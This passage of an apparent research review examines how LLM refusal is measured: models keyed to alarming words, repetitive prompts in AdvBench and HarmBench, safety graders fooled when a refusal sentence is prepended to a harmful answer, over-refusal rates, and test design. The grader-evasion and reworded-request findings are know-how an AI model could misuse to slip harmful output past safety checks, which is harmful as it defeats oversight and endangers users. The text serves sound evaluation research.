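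The evidence for missed harms is weaker than it appears from those figures. The harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 4 points, so many answers that no longer contained a refusal may still have been harmless. About a quarter of the harmful prompts had no suitable synonym for the key word, and language models, not people, checked whether the substitutions preserved the meaning.

The experiment also used fully trained models, so it doesn't show that safety training created the sensitivity. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita suggest repeating their measurements on copies of a model saved during training, to see when the sensitivity appears. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same harmful requests but different harmless ones. The first model's harmless prompts would never contain "kill", while the second's would contain it as often as the harmful prompts do. If reliance on wording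 causes both mistakes, the second model should refuse fewer harmless requests that contain the word and more harmful requests that avoid it.

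## Repetitive test prompts and unreliable graders

A model that refuses because it recognises alarming words will do well on a test whose harmful prompts are full of them, so the test can't reveal this weakness. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited two of the most widely used test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that both rely heavily on overtly alarming phrases and that AdvBench often repeats nearly the same request.

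### Near-copies in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter used a small sentence encoder to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts in each safety dataset. They counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a chosen threshold. For comparison, they did the same with random samples of school mathematics problems of the same size as each dataset.

At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-copies of others, and over 11% still are at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its 200 standard prompts have a near-copy, compared with 3.5% of the matching mathematics sample. However, the HarmBench figures at 0.9 are inconsistent. Golchin and Wetter report that 85% of the prompts are unique, so removing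 duplicates should have eliminated at least 15 prompts, but they kept all 200.

The result at 0.95 is more convincing than the one at 0.85 because many AdvBench prompts share the same opening words, so an encoder can rate two requests about different crimes as fairly similar. Mathematics problems are easier to tell apart because each is usually a short story with its own people and objects.

Near-copies shrink the effective sample because each one adds little new information. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts remained, so the average group has about 2.5 prompts. For $n$ prompts in equal groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

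$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on two prompts from the same group. If the model always treats near-copies alike, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective sample is 207. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it is about 296. Groups of unequal size would lower both figures.

Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts and another to 14%. The difference is about two standard errors with 520 independent prompts, but only about 1.25 with 207, which chance could easily produce. Repetition can also bias the measured rate. If 30 prompts ask for much the same thing and the model happens to refuse that request, one success is counted 30 times.

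Combining several benchmarks doesn't remove the problem of repetitive prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks and removed 27 that appeared in more than one, leaving 1,946. By contrast, matching near-copies removed 313 prompts from AdvBench alone. In addition, 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 questions come directly from AdvBench, so scores on the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

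Golchin and Wetter also tested ten models and found that they refused harmful requests much less often when the requests contained no overtly alarming words. This shows that the models relied on wording, but it doesn't show which training data taught them to. Golchin and Wetter suggest that developers' private safety data probably use similar language, because the effect appeared in models from many companies. However, they had no access to those data, and a model could also have picked up the association in pretraining. Both work for Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing models and so has a commercial interest in the finding that existing datasets are poor.

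### Graders that mistake a refusal sentence for safety

Most of the harmful response rates in this research depend on an automatic grader, which can learn shortcuts from its own training data. WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful, was trained on a dataset called WildGuardMix. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in this dataset are labeled "unharmful".

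Developers often collect the safe answers in a grader's training data from models that refuse, and the harmful answers from models that don't. The grader can then fit the labels by detecting refusal language, without checking whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took harmful answers and added a sentence of refusal to each, leaving the rest unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed a grader's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that weren't refusals.

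| Grader | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal sentence | By a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Not disclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Not disclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
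| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Not disclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety, 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These are percentages of all harmful answers, including those a grader had already missed. WildGuard caught 67.4% of the unaltered answers, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. GR-Train is almost as one-sided as WildGuardMix, with only 114 of its 19,750 refusals labelled harmful.

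The two graders trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it hardly reacted to refusals in particular. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe answers, including direct refusals, explanations of the harm, offers of other help and changes of subject. This variety may have kept the graders from equating safety with a stock refusal. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the graders also differ in size and starting model, and the larger Qwen3Guard did about as well with undisclosed data. Training one grader with and without the 5,200 answers would be a better test.

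General-purpose chat models have the same weakness to very different degrees. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), a refusal placed before a harmful answer reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude's. Instructions to ignore tone cut GPT-4o-mini's errors to about a tenth. However, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that graders mostly applied their own standard of safety even when researchers gave them a different policy.

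GPT-4o-mini also graded the curriculum experiments by Kumar and colleagues, where it judged some harmful answers safe. The shortcut might explain some of those errors, but tests with inserted sentences don't measure how often real answers combine a refusal with harmful help. When real answers do combine them, the error would favour models trained on fixed refusals over models trained to explain.

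### Errors that differ between familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Graders' errors vary across prompts and answers, which can make comparisons between groups of prompts misleading. If the errors were the same everywhere, they would still distort harmful response rates, but those comparisons would often point in the right direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human labels and found them close to chance on answers to unfamiliar attacks or from unfamiliar models. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points.

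Grader errors can hide a generalisation gap. Suppose a model's true harmful response rate is 5% on familiar prompts and 20% on unfamiliar ones. If the grader misses 10% of the harmful answers to familiar prompts and 40% of those to unfamiliar ones, the measured rates are 4.5% and 12%, and the measured gap is 7.5 points instead of 15. A grader that wrongly flagged many harmless answers to unfamiliar prompts would widen the measured gap and could create one where none exists.

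*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that graders were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance and better on overt harms such as violence. In the curriculum experiments, unqualified professional advice was one of the scarce categories with the highest measured rates of harmful answers. Part of the difference in measured rates between scarce and common harms could therefore come from grading.

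### Refusal tests in developers' reports

Developers report refusal tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated good models from better ones. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* described Anthropic's test of harmful requests as saturated, with a score of 99.78%. Anthropic introduced harder tests of its safeguards with Claude Opus 4.6.

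Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, without a system prompt, the model answered 96.34% of harmful requests safely and refused 0.09% of harmless ones, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. On the Claude.ai website, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, it answered more harmful requests safely (98.54%) but also refused more harmless ones (0.47%). Opus 5's score on harmful requests is lower than the 99.78% for Opus 4.5, but its refusals aren't necessarily worse, since Anthropic routinely updates its tests.

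The card gives the 96.34% figure a margin of error of 0.16 points. If the seven languages contain translations of the same requests, the results are correlated like those from AdvBench's near-copies, and the margin would be too narrow unless Anthropic allowed for the correlation. Anthropic's reviewers also found that failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play, which suggests that framing matters even when the average is high.

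OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests built from difficult real conversations, which OpenAI introduced because earlier tests were nearly saturated. It also describes a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models, half of them by an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Scoring the two halves separately would show how well refusals generalize to a new source of attacks. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on the whole set, and says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

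Comparisons with those earlier models need care, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly and told the attackers to defeat past models. A new model with as many weaknesses, but different ones, would score better on these tests. OpenAI notes that the older models' low scores on the jailbreaks are expected.

New and harder prompts make these tests more informative about safety. To measure overfitting, a developer would also need the same model's harmful response rate on its training prompts.

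### How to measure both gaps

A sound test would apply one measure, such as the harmful response rate, to training prompts, held-out prompts from the same source and prompts from a new source. The model would generate all the answers with the same settings, and the same grader would judge them. The difference in rates between training and held-out prompts would measure textbook overfitting, and the difference between held-out and new-source prompts would measure failure to generalise out of distribution.

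Razin and colleagues measured refusals on training prompts and on test prompts from the same source, while Yang and colleagues compared prompts from the same source with prompts from outside it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses the same refusal measure and grader for its held-out political prompts and a separate out-of-distribution set.

A model may do worse on prompts from a new source because they are harder rather than because they are unfamiliar. To tell which, researchers could train one copy of a model on source A and another on source B, with equal numbers of examples and similar answers, then test both copies on held-out prompts from each source. The rates below are invented.

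| Training source | Harmful response rate on A | Harmful response rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% |
| B | 15% | 12% |

The model trained on A gives harmful answers to 5% of A's prompts and 25% of B's, a gap of 20 points. The model trained on B gives harmful answers to 12% of B's prompts. That is 7 points higher than the first model's rate on A, which suggests that B is harder. The other 13 points are the difference between the two models on B's prompts, so they come from training on a different source.

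Researchers should remove near-copies before splitting the data. If one copy ends up in training and another among the held-out prompts, the model has in effect already seen that test prompt, and overfitting looks smaller than it is. Researchers should split a collection such as BeaverTails, which has several answers to each prompt, by prompt and not by question-answer pair. Deliberate rewordings are still useful if each group counts as one request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) groups paraphrases with the same intent to test whether a small change in wording turns an accepted request into a refused one.

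The sets must also be large enough. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of training prompts and 5% of same-source prompts. Each set would need nearly 600 distinct prompts for a test to detect that difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. AdvBench has only 207 after near-copies are removed.

Over-refusal needs its own tests, using harmless prompts from each source that look harmful. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that over-refusal rates depended substantially on the benchmark. In the same audit, two graders from different model families agreed closely about over-refusal but differed on partial answers and answers with disclaimers. People should therefore check a sample of answers from every set, including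 answers graded as safe, to estimate the grader's errors on each set.

Finally, researchers need to repeat the training, because more test prompts can't reduce the variation between training runs. In the curriculum experiments, Qwen's harmful response rate on AdvBench after ordinary DPO varied so much that the average of three runs had a standard error of nearly 6 points, almost twice a 3-point gap.
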